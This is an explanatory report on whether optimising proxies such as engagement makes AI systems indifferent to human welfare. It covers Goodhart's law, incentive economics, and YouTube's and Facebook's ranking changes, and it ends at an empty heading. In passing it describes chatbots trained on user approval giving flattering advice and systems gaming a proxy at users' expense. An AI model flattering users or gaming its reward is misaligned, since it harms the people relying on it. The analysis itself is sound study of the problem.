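# Whether optimising a proxy metric such as engagement makes AI systems indifferent to human welfare

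## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Schools use test scores to measure teaching, police forces use arrests to measure crime, and companies use clicks to measure what people like to read or watch. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, give these examples and also describe a case where the gap between proxy and goal was easy to miss. Researchers who searched medical records for early signs of stroke found that a colonoscopy or a benign breast lump helped predict it. Strokes were recorded by billing code, which a patient gets only by seeing a doctor, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

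To optimise is to choose whatever makes a number as high as possible, or as low as possible if it counts errors. In an AI system the number comes from an objective function, which Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* describes as a piece of code that defines how good a possible output would be. The true goal is what the designer or user wants from the system, which in this report usually means human welfare.

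Critics claim that software which optimises a proxy gives human welfare no weight and will sacrifice it whenever that raises the score. They have mostly said this about social media, where the proxy is engagement, and more recently about chatbots, which companies train partly on users' approval.

Engagement is recorded use of a service, such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time and return visits. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop between platform staff and academics, limits the term to actions on a particular item and calls return visits "retention". Engagement appeals to engineers because it is available at once: after every post, the user either clicks or doesn't. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains, a company may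 want revenue, contented users and perhaps some civic good, but nobody has a reliable way to connect those aims to the choice of one post for one person at one moment.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes. It can't be measured directly, so studies approximate it. Some ask people about their lives (the standard survey question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?"). Others look for considered preferences, meaning what people want when they stop to think, or find out what people would pay to keep a service or be rid of it. These measures can disagree with one another and with engagement. For example, *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote that people engage more with posts close to the edge of what the site allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the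 content".

### How a feed puts posts in order

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) gives an insider account of Facebook's. Each user has more than a thousand candidate posts, which a lightweight model cuts to about 500. Heavier models then predict how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it and so on. The system combines these predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. A last pass adds variety, so that the user does not see one video after another. The ranking code that X (formerly Twitter) made public follows the same pattern and combines engagement predictions into a weighted final score. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the release to 20 January 2026.

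Without the refinements, the calculation is

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,i)$$

where *P* is the predicted chance that user *u* takes action *a* on seeing post *i*, and *w* is the weight that engineers have given that action. Multiply each chance by its weight, add up, sort.

Suppose a feed has to rank two posts for one user. One is a friend's account of learning to swim at fifty, and the other is a stranger's post mocking people from the user's home town. All the numbers in this example are invented.

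| Action | Weight | Friend's post: chance | Friend's post: points | Stranger's post: chance | Stranger's post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| Score | | | 0.70 | | 1.50 |

The sneering post ranks first. The user replies to it, argues with strangers for half an hour and regrets it at bedtime. Regret is not one of the actions in the table, so the post would score 1.50 whether she forgot the argument by morning or lost a night's sleep over it.

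Real formulas have more terms, and some lower a post's score. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Twitter's formula put a high weight on the predicted chance of negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet". If we add a row for that button with a weight of −20, and chances of 0.001 for the friend's post and 0.05 for the stranger's, the scores become 0.68 and 0.50, and the friend's post ranks first. A score built entirely from recorded actions can therefore reflect some dislike, provided people press the button. If most of those who regret such quarrels never press it, the predicted chance stays near zero and the stranger's post stays on top.

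### The argument in steps

1. Welfare is hard to measure.
2. So developers train the system on something they can measure.
3. Training favours whatever raises the measure.
4. So welfare gets no weight of its own.
5. So welfare falls when it competes with the measure.

Only some parts of the claim are true by definition, and much of the disagreement comes from treating all or none of them that way.

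The claim that training favours whatever raises the measure is close to a definition of training. Thomas and Uminsky cite a textbook definition of training as a search for parameters that significantly reduce a cost function, which typically includes a measure of performance. This definition does not guarantee that the search succeeds, or that the trained system behaves the same way in situations unlike its training. If the measure has no term for welfare, then by definition welfare gets no weight of its own, and two outcomes that differ only in welfare get the same score. Welfare can still affect the score indirectly, through its effect on clicks.

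There is decent evidence that welfare is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 of a standard deviation over one to six months, too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a new ranking with a group that had gone six months without it, and found no difference in general well-being. The survey may have been too insensitive, or the effect may have been small, and Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading such results as proof of no effect. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) still calls measuring and optimising for long-term well-being an open challenge. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) is more hopeful. It notes that established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life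 Scale already exist, and suggests that developers could follow up with willing users days or weeks after a conversation, at first to evaluate a system and later, if the answers prove valid, to train it. If that works, the argument's starting premise, that welfare is hard to measure, would no longer hold.

Whether developers train only on what is easy to record depends on the company. Facebook's engineers say that they survey people on whether a post was worth their time and use the answers in the score. Five of the seven platforms at the one-day workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise were already using surveys about particular items. But surveys reach few people, so platforms have to predict everyone else's answers. One platform put the correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. That is a faint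 signal of what people value, and "worth your time" rates a single post rather than how someone's life is going.

The final step, that welfare falls, needs the most evidence. Welfare and the measure must conflict somewhere, and the system must optimise the measure far enough to reach that conflict. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) puts the claim in a strong form: "If outrage increases attention, the system learns outrage." That seems right, but it depends on whether outrage does increase attention. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect that it does. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and easier to predict, so a system that learns from behaviour will favour posts that provoke them. She calls the resulting mismatch functional, meaning that the software works as designed and nobody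 intended the outcome. This mechanism is plausible, but it does not show how much welfare people lose, and Lerman herself notes that researchers still dispute the causal effect of social media on mental health.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a newest-first timeline by asking users how much they valued the tweets in each. Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, but they rated the political ones lower, by 0.18.

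Optimising an objective with no term for welfare can still do good as long as the proxy and welfare rise together. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, describes a university department that sets out to maximise its publication count. At first the research improves. Later the department floods journals with variations on the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Neth also distinguishes proxies that cover part of what matters from proxies that cover something else that tends to accompany it. Engagement seems to be mostly the second kind. More clicks don't in themselves make anyone's life better, so the case for engagement depends on how reliably it accompanies things that do.

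### What "indifferent" can mean

Someone who calls a system indifferent to welfare may be talking about its objective, its behaviour or its motives.

An indifferent objective has no term for welfare, so a change in welfare alone leaves the score unchanged. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the idea with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because nothing in the reward depends on the vase. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they may not manage to list everything else in the room that could break. The paper says that an objective covering one aspect of the world "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". Anyone with access to an objective can read it to check whether it has a term for welfare.

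A system behaves indifferently if its choices stay the same when their effect on welfare changes but the proxy score does not. Reading the code will not always show whether a system does this. A feed's ranking formula may include predicted survey answers, yet the feed may still behave indifferently because the predictions are too weak to distinguish posts people regret from posts they don't. Conversely, a chatbot trained first on human writing and then only on users' ratings may still steer people away from danger where the ratings give it no reason to, because it learned to do so from the writing.

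Saying that a system has an indifferent motive is a stronger claim. It means that the system has goals of its own and human welfare is not one of them. The weighted sum above is just arithmetic and has no goals in that sense. It is harder to say whether systems that make and carry out plans have indifferent motives, and knowing that their objective is indifferent does not settle it.

None of these is hostility. A hostile feed would put the sneer on top because it upsets the user, as if welfare had a negative weight. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* compares AI systems to the fairy-tale genie, who takes wishes literally but is not malicious. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay attributes online adverts with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus to low click rates, although people who see them imagine that somebody enjoys disgusting them. According to the essay, so few people click on any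 advert that the fungus advert counts as a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks on it, and the viewers who recoil and leave the page are not counted.

Actual harm is also a separate matter, because it concerns what happens to people. A system whose objective includes welfare can still make people worse off if it predicts their welfare badly, and people can end up better off with an indifferent system through luck or because its designers picked a good proxy.

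### A test for indifferent behaviour

The definition of indifferent behaviour suggests an experiment: hold the proxy score fixed, vary the effect on welfare, and see whether the choice changes.

To test a feed, a tester could collect many pairs of posts with equal scores, where one post in each pair leaves its reader worse off. If the feed puts the harmful post first about half the time, it is indifferent. If it does so less often, something other than the score is responding to welfare. If it does so more often, the feed is behaving as a hostile one would, whatever the cause. The result is known in advance for software that only sorts by the score, so the test is more informative for systems whose choices can't be read off a formula. To test a chatbot, the tester could write two versions of a request for advice in which a flattering answer would earn the same approval, but acting on it would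 waste the user's afternoon in one version and lose their savings in the other. A chatbot that flatters equally in both is behaving indifferently, at least on that request.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives a related formal definition. A variable has a "response incentive" if, under every optimal policy, some change to it would change the decision in some circumstances. In the paper's example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online, and the number of graduate students has a response incentive but the reviews of the lecturer's recent papers do not. The definition is looser than the test above in one way, because welfare can have a response incentive only because it affects the proxy. If miserable users log off, a system that maximises engagement has a reason to respond to misery, even if welfare counts for nothing beyond the visits it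 brings. The test above excludes such cases by holding the score fixed. The definition also covers only optimal policies, and real systems are trained approximations.

The test is hard to carry out. The tester needs a measure of welfare, which brings back the first step of the argument. The tester also needs each post's real score. Cunningham and colleagues note that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of terms beyond the basic engagement predictions, so two posts with equal likes may have very different scores.

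A test also has to specify which level of the platform it examines. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can "maximise" something: the formula that ranks posts, the one- to two-week experiments that decide whether a change goes live, the six- to twelve-month comparisons companies use to judge their teams, and the company's overall goals. Welfare can be missing from the formula but still count at a higher level. For example, if staff reject changes that lead to complaints, the feed will respond to welfare over a year, even though it does not on any given evening.

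## Goodhart's law and the economics of paying for what can be measured, 1969 to 2018

The argument about feeds and chatbots is a special case of an older one about schools, central banks and firms. In the 1970s several social scientists noticed that measures tend to become unreliable once people act on them. Economists later worked out when rewarding a measure is still worthwhile. Their work helps here because it shows that a measure may stop being informative without the thing it stood for getting worse, two outcomes that are easily confused.

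### Four versions of one observation

The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated his law in various ways from 1969 onwards, and the well-known version dates from 1976. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" behind it. For example, school achievement tests can be good indicators of what pupils know when teaching is ordinary. When scores become the goal of the teaching, the tests lose their value as indicators and the teaching suffers too. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with describing the problem first and adds that Goodhart noticed it independently.

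Charles Goodhart's version was about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, Goodhart and other economists at the Bank of England estimated equations for how much money people and firms would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. If such an equation holds, a central bank can steer the quantity of money by changing interest rates. One of the Bank's papers described its equations as accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* re-examined those findings in the light of later experience. In July 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart remarked that a regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

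He recalls this in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) as a "humorous, throwaway line". He explains that the oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 would probably have weakened the old relationships anyway, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities that central banks had chosen as targets. That is an impression from a few turbulent years, and part of the pattern could arise even if targeting had no effect. If officials pick whichever quantity has fitted best so far, some of that fit was probably luck, and it will look worse afterwards.

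In the best-known wording of Goodhart's law, a measure that turns into a target "ceases to be a good measure". That wording comes from a 1997 article on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on a line by Keith Hoskin. Goodhart had said only that a relationship between quantities tends to collapse when someone tries to use it for control. Strathern's version covers any single measure and drops the qualification "tends to". She wrote that the more an upper-second-class degree becomes the expected result, the worse it discriminates between individual students. But a grade can lose that power because everybody has learned more. A measure can therefore get worse in Strathern's sense while the goal improves, so her version alone gives no reason to expect harm.

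*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, examines what people do when their employer rewards one thing and hopes for another. Kerr observed that universities hope for good teaching but reward publications. An insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones often kept quiet, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" A feed that relies on the "not interested" button similarly misses problems that users don't report.

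Some of Kerr's cases are weaker. Courts in Broward County, Florida, paid psychiatrists $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of 598 proceedings that began and ended in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. But Kerr doesn't say how many of these people really were incapacitated, or give comparable figures for counties that pay a flat fee.

Kerr didn't think rewards determine all behaviour. Some soldiers are patriotic, and some employees care about doing their job well even when the pay scheme doesn't reward it. In those cases, he wrote, the person handing out rewards is "only a fortunate bystander". Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to pursue two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a wise way to do so. This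 seems right for some employers, but only where something other than the reward keeps people working towards the second goal.

### When weak incentives are best

In the standard economic model of incentives, a "principal" (such as an employer) pays an "agent" (a worker) according to output, which includes everything the principal cares about except the wage bill. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, admits to "continuing embarrassment" that this model cannot express Kerr's title. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, had already developed a model that could, in which the agent has several tasks and the principal can measure some of them better than others.

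Take their example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. The bonus makes teachers work harder on the basic skills that the tests cover. It also makes every hour spent on curiosity or clear speaking more expensive, because the teacher could have spent that hour earning the bonus. If the school can't measure those other skills at all, and the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate on the measured task is

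$$b=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The *C* terms describe how the teacher's cost of effort changes, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an extra hour of test practice is worth 3, an hour of discussion is worth 4, and each extra hour of practice displaces half an hour of discussion. The best bonus is 3 − 4 × ½ = 1, a third of what the practice is worth. If each hour of practice displaced a full hour of discussion, the best bonus would be −1, so the school should penalise high scores. If practice made discussion easier to teach, the ratio would be negative and the best bonus would exceed 3. For a teacher who dislikes risk, the full formula lowers the bonus further when scores are noisy.

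Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a starker result, for a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. The proof assumes that the builder finds an hour of effort equally hard on either task, that he is happy to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that the job is worthless if he entirely neglects the unmeasured part. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads him to put all his effort into finishing on time, which makes the job worthless. If he is penalised for punctuality, he ignores the schedule and works less. With a fixed wage, he does the amount of work he doesn't mind doing and, having no reason to prefer either task, divides his effort as the homeowner asks. The fixed wage is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

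The result depends heavily on the builder's willingness to work without a bonus, which has no obvious counterpart in a feed. A ranking formula with every weight at zero puts posts in arbitrary order, so a platform has no equivalent of a fixed wage and can only lower the weight on engagement relative to something else. A chatbot is closer to the builder, since it has learned from human writing before anyone rewards it for approval.

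As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein, which found that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure. They also cite fast food, where franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned stores typically got no explicit bonus. Both patterns fit the theory, though firms may have other reasons for them. Strong pay for a measure can still work well when the measure covers most of the job. Gibbons mentions one such exception, from Edward Lazear's study of a firm that installs car windscreens. When the firm replaced salaries with pay per windscreen, output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the job attracted workers who did well under the new scheme.

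The right strength for an incentive also depends on what the agent already cares about. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, show that a company whose profits are easier to measure than its social impact may do best to appoint a manager biased towards impact. It can then offer strong rewards for profit without distorting how the manager divides resources. Judging whether an incentive is safe or damaging therefore requires knowing the agent's preferences as well as the incentive scheme.

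### Baker's model of a distorted measure

Test scores leave something out, and other measures do worse by rewarding actions that destroy value. The economist George Baker built a model that covers both cases. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. Gibbons sets out a simple version in which the agent doesn't mind risk, so only distortion matters.

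The agent chooses how much of two actions to take, $a=(a_1,a_2)$. The value to the principal is $f\cdot a=f_1a_1+f_2a_2$, and the measure is $g\cdot a$. Random noise affects both but averages out. The agent earns *b* per unit of the measure, and effort costs the agent half the sum of the squared actions.

1. The agent maximises pay minus effort, $b\,(g\cdot a)-\tfrac12(a_1^2+a_2^2)$, and so chooses $a=bg$. The value vector *f* plays no part in this choice.
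2. The surplus, which is value minus effort, is then $b\,(f\cdot g)-\tfrac12b^2(g\cdot g)$.
3. The surplus is largest at

$$b^*=\frac{f\cdot g}{g\cdot g}=\frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between *f* and *g*. When the two vectors point the same way, strong incentives are good. When they are at right angles, the best bonus is zero.

In an invented example, the first action is finding posts that people are glad to have seen, and the second is keeping people out of pointless quarrels. Each is worth 1 per unit, so f = (1, 1). A unit of the first action raises engagement by 1, but a unit of the second lowers it by 0.5 because quarrels produce comments, so g = (1, −0.5). Then f·g = 0.5 and g·g = 1.25, so the best bonus is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

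| Bonus *b* | First action | Second action | Measure | Value | Effort cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

At *b* = 1 the measure is at its highest yet, but the surplus is −0.125, which is worse than paying nothing. The second action is negative at every positive bonus, including the best one, meaning that the agent starts quarrels. A principal who could pay for value directly would get actions of (1, 1) and a surplus of 1, compared with 0.1 under the best contract on this measure.

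But the value column keeps rising. The surplus falls only because the cost of effort rises, and for a feed that effort is mostly computing and engineers' time, which the company pays for. Because the agent's actions grow in proportion to the bonus, and value in proportion to the actions, a bigger bonus always raises value if f·g is positive and always lowers it if f·g is negative. If quarrels had raised engagement by 1.5 a unit, f·g would have been −0.5 and every positive bonus would have reduced value. Baker's model therefore shows how a distorted measure wastes incentives, but it can't produce overoptimisation, in which value first rises and then falls, without further assumptions, such as those of a later theorem on unmentioned attributes.

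The model also implies that a measure should be judged by whether it induces valuable actions, not by how closely it correlates with value. Gibbons, following Baker, compares a division's earnings with the firm's share price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may correlate highly, yet a manager who earns a bonus on earnings will neglect the long run. The same applies to a platform. If people use an app more and also feel happier during school holidays, engagement and happiness will rise together, but this correlation doesn't show how happiness changes when engineers alter the ranking to raise engagement. An experiment on the ranking is much better evidence.

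Better knowledge can make distortion worse. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) gives the example of a chief executive who knows how cutting emissions would affect both profits and the firm's environmental score. Strong incentives lead her to use that knowledge, and if the score is imperfect, she does whatever raises it at little cost to profits. A recommender system that predicts clicks more accurately poses a similar problem. However, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, found that the best bonus may rise with distortion once workers also consider their future careers and targets.

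### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures by mechanism, expanding on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. It defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Campbell and Goodhart originally discussed. They argue that the importance of each effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they worry about AI in particular. The engagement examples below are invented.

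Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose that a post's click score *M* is the sum of how much readers value it, *G*, and luck, *N*, such as a good time of day. Whoever picks the posts with the highest scores picks lucky posts as well as valuable ones. If *G* and *N* are independent and normally distributed around zero, then

$$E[G\mid M]=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_N^2}\,M$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a post that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, and a post that scores 6 has an expected value of 3. This is disappointing but not harmful, because picking the highest score is still the best policy. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this the most benign of the four effects and the hardest to avoid. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, recommends "just use Bayes", which here means halving the score to estimate the value.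 *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that such unavoidable error is beside the point of the law, which is about things going unexpectedly wrong. That seems fair for normal noise, but other kinds of noise can cause worse surprises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether overoptimising is merely useless or harmful depends on how often very large errors occur.

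Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a metric beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Basketball ability tends to rise with height, but the tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, people who watch a video site for up to an hour a day might like it more the longer they watch, but that pattern may not hold if a recommender raises viewing to five hours. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two reasons why such relationships fail. The analysts may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line through the start of a curve, or the world may work differently past some boundary, for instance where viewing starts to reduce sleep.

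*Goodhart Taxonomy* uses an example to show that the goal can rise and then fall even when nobody is cheating. The example takes a scatter of points whose proxy and goal values are positively correlated, and removes all those outside a large circle. An optimiser then draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. With more draws, the chosen point at first improves on both measures, but with enough draws it ends up near the edge of the circle where the proxy is highest and the goal is only average. In this example, optimisation at worst gains nothing. Where high values of the proxy use up something people need, such as sleep, extremal Goodhart can leave them worse off than no optimisation. *Embedded Agency* adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change comes abruptly as a system scales up.

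Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. For example, satisfied users open an app often, so a company uses openings to measure satisfaction, then sends more notifications to increase them. Openings rise because people respond to the notifications, but satisfaction stays the same. If the company had only selected users who already opened the app often, it would still have found satisfied ones, so the relationship failed because the company intervened. Manheim and Garrabrant call this version metric manipulation, and also cover interventions on a common cause of goal and proxy or on a link between them. The goal need not change at all, so harm requires a side effect, which in this case would be the interruptions. Software that learns when to send notifications looks like an AI example of causal Goodhart, though Garrabrant wrote that he could not think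 of a good one.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. A propagandist who learns that comments push a post up the feed can add provocations to his message, even though the platform has offered him no reward. Or the platform may create the incentive itself, by sharing advertising revenue with video makers according to views. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second case a Cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. The British offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the number of cobras rose. Of the four variants, adversarial Goodhart gives the strongest reason to expect harm, because the other party may gain at users' expense. It doesn't guarantee harm, since some video makers will respond to the incentive by making better videos.

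Garrabrant considers adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. He suggests keeping the proxy secret when adversaries are of ordinary intelligence. Secrecy conflicts with public scrutiny. When X published its ranking code, it helped critics check what the feed rewards, but it also helped people who wanted to game the feed.

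## Platforms make engagement their objective, 2009 to 2021

YouTube and Facebook have changed the measures behind their feeds several times, usually because staff noticed that the current measure rewarded something they didn't want. The companies explained many of these changes in their own posts, which put them in a good light. A less flattering record of Facebook comes from a large collection of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Many of the documents are notes by individual employees, who often disagreed with one another, so a memo doesn't necessarily reflect the company's view.

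Neither YouTube nor Facebook began with a personal ranking. In 2008 YouTube recommended whatever was most popular, and few people watched the recommended videos. Facebook's News Feed, launched in 2006, at first showed the newest posts first. In 2009 the company added the "like" button and began sorting the default view by popularity. In *Building a Better News Feed for You*, Mosseri (2016) wrote that ranking is needed because people share far more than anyone can read, and that if the ranking is wrong, users don't engage and they leave dissatisfied. On that view, engagement is a sign of satisfaction, so raising it seems to serve the user.

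### YouTube replaces clicks with watch time

Until 2012 YouTube favoured videos that attracted clicks. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that the company learned in 2011 that viewers were also clicking on videos that disappointed them. In his example, someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise tennis, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer clicks through several more like it before finding any play, and each of those videos gains a click. When YouTube announced in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) that it would favour watch time instead, it gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example of the problem.

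The new system favoured videos that lengthened the viewer's whole session, including whatever they watched afterwards. Views immediately fell by 20%, and the company accepted the loss. YouTube said that "if viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". Its announcement supported this only with viewing figures, which would also have risen if people had found it harder to stop. YouTube also gave a commercial motive. The average household watched several hours of television a day, and the company wanted YouTube to become the most important medium in more people's lives. According to the company's account in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, watch time then grew by 50% a year, although much of that might have happened anyway because the site was growing.

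Watch time fixed the thumbnail problem but did not capture whether viewers regretted the time they spent. Goodrow admits staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. A video that answers a viewer's question in forty seconds also scores poorly on watch time, even if that was all she needed, unless she stays to watch something else.

YouTube later added surveys that ask some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts the time they spent on the video as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model trained on these ratings predicts how other viewers would have answered, and engineers test it on survey answers withheld from training. Goodrow doesn't say how accurate it is. In an interview with Tubefilter (2021), he called satisfaction the most important thing for the recommendation system "after responsibility".

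### YouTube demotes borderline videos

Goodrow used "responsibility" to mean rules that can overrule the other signals. The rules are needed because surveys have a weakness, which is that a person may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. As more people came to YouTube for news, the company decided it didn't want to recommend such videos, even to viewers who liked them.

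In 2011 YouTube built classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories, to keep racy or violent videos out of recommendations. In 2015 staff noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's home pages and demoted those too. In 2019 the company extended the approach to "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. Human evaluators judge whether a video is inaccurate, hateful or likely to cause harm, among other things, and a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site. According to YouTube, the change cut by 70% Americans' viewing of borderline videos that the system recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. That figure excludes views from subscriptions, searches and links from other sites, and by 2021 most views of borderline content came from sources other than those recommendations.

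Goodrow denies that the old system had benefited from such material. Demoting the tabloid videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on them. This comparison is useful evidence against the assumption that worse content always holds people longer. His other argument is weaker. He says flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round, and that borderline content satisfies only a very small portion of viewers. But a video doesn't have to appeal to the average viewer for a personalised recommender to promote it, because the recommender's job, as Goodrow himself describes it, is to find each video's audience.

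### Facebook rewards "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's best-documented change began in late 2017, with the stated purpose of improving welfare. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) argued that health and happiness depend heavily on the strength of a person's relationships. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg complained, in a post quoted by Nieman Lab (2018), that watching video or reading news on the site was too often "just a passive experience". *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) promised more posts that people would want to discuss with friends and fewer from publishers and businesses. Zuckerberg expected time on the site and some measures of engagement to fall.

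Staff were also worried about the business. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Hagey and Horwitz's (2021) Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found that managers feared users might eventually leave altogether. A data scientist later wrote that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why". In a training video, an employee said that the company had an ethical duty not to turn people into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Both the ethical and the business motive may have been real, but only the decline in comments and posts showed up on the company's dashboards every week.

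The new measure, meaningful social interactions (MSI), gave points to each interaction. The following weights are from an internal note of December 2017, as reported by Metz in the CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The Journal reported the same weights except for replies to event invitations.

| Interaction | Points at launch |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad, angry) | 5 |
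| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 in Metz; 5 or 30, depending on type, in Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant containing at least five different words or word fragments. Messages and reshares also qualified if they contained a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

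Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 40 likes and 4 "love" reactions from friends, and that interactions between friends count in full. That makes 40 + 4 × 5 = 60 points. A political link gets ten long comments from strangers calling each other idiots. That makes 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points. The discount for strangers is steep, but a long comment counts for so much that the quarrel still wins. (The posts are invented.)

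The employees who set the weights had a little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. The answers suggested that people cared more about who interacted with them than how. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. The team also predicted how much each kind of feedback encouraged people to post again, using experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments.

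So the weights combined an estimate of what people valued with an estimate of what kept them posting. A condolence and an insult of the same length both scored 30 points. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the note mentions no survey about the content of the posts or comments.

Facebook used its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric both to order posts in the feed and to measure whether the feed was succeeding. Managers therefore judged changes to the feed partly by the same points the feed was arranged to raise.

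### What Facebook's staff found

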